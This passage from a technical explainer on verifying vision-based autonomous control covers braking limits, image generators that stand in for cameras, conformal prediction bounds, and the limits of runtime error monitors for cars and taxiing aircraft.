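Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's braking limit, not from the controller. The car's maximum deceleration is 7.93 m/s², so about 32% of the starting combinations are too fast and too close to the obstacle for even full braking to prevent a collision.

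For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose latent variables represent physical conditions, such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. Its images scored an average of 0.82 (1 means identical structure) against images from a simulator, compared with 0.49 for the earlier generator. But an average can hide a single misleading image, which could cause a crash. The comparison also used no images from a real camera, and no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera.

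The proof allows the lighting to change freely from one step to the next, although it stayed constant during each training drive. This is sound but can be too pessimistic, as in the example of the car whose mass could change between accelerating and braking.

The choice of controller involves another compromise, between accuracy and how much can be proved safe. The colour result uses a simpler perception network than the original benchmark, and its distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original type. But in about ten GPU-hours, the verifier could prove only 10 cells safe with the original type, compared with 120 with the simpler one.

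A generator can also make a proof easier by leaving out variation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state. The reachable sets computed with it were 2 to 637 times smaller than those computed with a generator that has latent variables. Some of this reduction comes from more accurate images, but a proof with one image per state also doesn't cover changes in lighting at that state.

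### Bound the error, watch for it or accept a probability

Bounding the model error works best when physics limits that error. An engineer can weigh a car or test its brakes on ice, use the results to set ranges for mass and friction, and then prove safety for every value in those ranges. The proof does not show that the real car stays within them. No comparable limit is known for the difference between generated and real images.

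Data can supply a statistical bound instead. In conformal prediction, an engineer records the model's largest error on each of, for example, 99 new trajectories and uses the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. The error on the next trajectory will stay within the bound with at least 95% probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of calibration for a linear model and then computes the reachable states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to systems that rely on perception. This guarantee holds only if the next trajectory comes from the same process as the other 99. An attacker can break this condition by steering the system into states where the model is inaccurate.

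A monitor can check the model while the system runs by comparing each reading with the one the model predicted. Suppose a monitor for x′ = 1.05x + u + w subtracts 1.05 times the current reading, plus u, from the next reading. If the current and next reading errors are δ and δ′, the result is

w + δ′ − 1.05δ.

When the assumptions hold, the monitored value is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.105 = 0.255, so the monitor can raise an alarm above 0.255 without false alarms. But if the real model error is a constant 0.25, five times the assumed limit, and every reading is 0.1 too low, the monitored value is exactly 0.255 and the monitor raises no alarm. Starting from zero, x passes the unsafe limit of 0.5 at the third step and approaches 0.667.

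Averaging over 100 steps would mostly cancel the reading errors and reveal the error clearly, but by then x would have been unsafe for 97 steps. A monitor therefore adds to a guarantee only if someone also proves that it detects the fault early enough for a fallback controller to keep the system safe.

A monitor for a camera could check whether the generator can produce an image close to the current one. This would probably detect snow on the runway. It would not detect a false centre line that makes the image look like a normal view from a different position, because the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position either.

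If a probabilistic guarantee were acceptable, engineers could measure how well the taxiing proof covers images from the real camera. Suppose they took 10,000 new images at random from real taxi runs and found that each was within r of a generated image of the same state. They could then be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of images are farther away. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the benchmark updates the steering once a second, so a 16-second run uses 16 images. If the proof covered every image within r of a generated one and the dynamics were correct, at most about 0.5% of such runs would contain an image the proof doesn't cover. That figure would hold for ordinary runs under the conditions in which the engineers took the images, but not for runs where someone had painted a false line on the runway.
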